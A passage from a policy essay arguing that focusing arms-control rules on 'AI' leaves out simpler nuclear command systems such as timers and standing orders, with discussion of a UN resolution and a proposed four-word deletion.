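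Critics reply that attention goes to the wrong risks. In AI Frontiers, Singer complains of incentives that steer people towards familiar tropes and away from the real risks. An article in War on the Rocks argues similarly that preventing a "Skynet" (the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films) does little to reduce the danger of an unintended launch. Both are mainly concerned with AI misleading or hurrying the people who decide. Neither calls for more attention to timers and standing orders, so their complaint supports only part of the claim that the label distracts from simple systems.

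There is a good case that the label "AI" narrows the rules governments write. The American law and the second paragraph of the UN resolution both cover only AI, though their purpose did not require that limit. A president deserves protection from a faulty fixed rule as much as from a faulty neural network. The 2022 paper and the first paragraph of the resolution avoid this narrowing, and the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on is narrow for other reasons.

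The claim that AI draws money away from work on old command systems is only a suspicion. Supporting it would take evidence that a foundation or ministry cut that work to pay for work on AI, and there seem to be no published figures that show this. The label could just as plausibly bring money in, since a researcher who wants to study Pakistani warning radars may find it easier to get a grant by putting "AI" in the title.

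Neither effect has mattered much so far for the weaker nuclear states. The resolution's second paragraph would not cover a timer in Pyongyang, but North Korea rejected the whole text. The gap matters more for Pakistan, India and China, which abstained and might one day accept something similar. Their diplomats could then agree to a rule about AI without giving anything up, and their armed forces could keep building fixed-rule warning systems that have three to five minutes to react.

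The Assembly could fix this by deleting four words, "that integrate artificial intelligence", from the second paragraph of its resolution, so that states would have to describe how people control every nuclear command system. To cover standing orders too, it would have to ask that someone with authority decide on nuclear use after the attack has begun, knowing what has happened. That requirement would be much harder to negotiate, because it would forbid the pre-delegation that the United States relied on in the Cold War and that Pakistan may soon want for its submarines.
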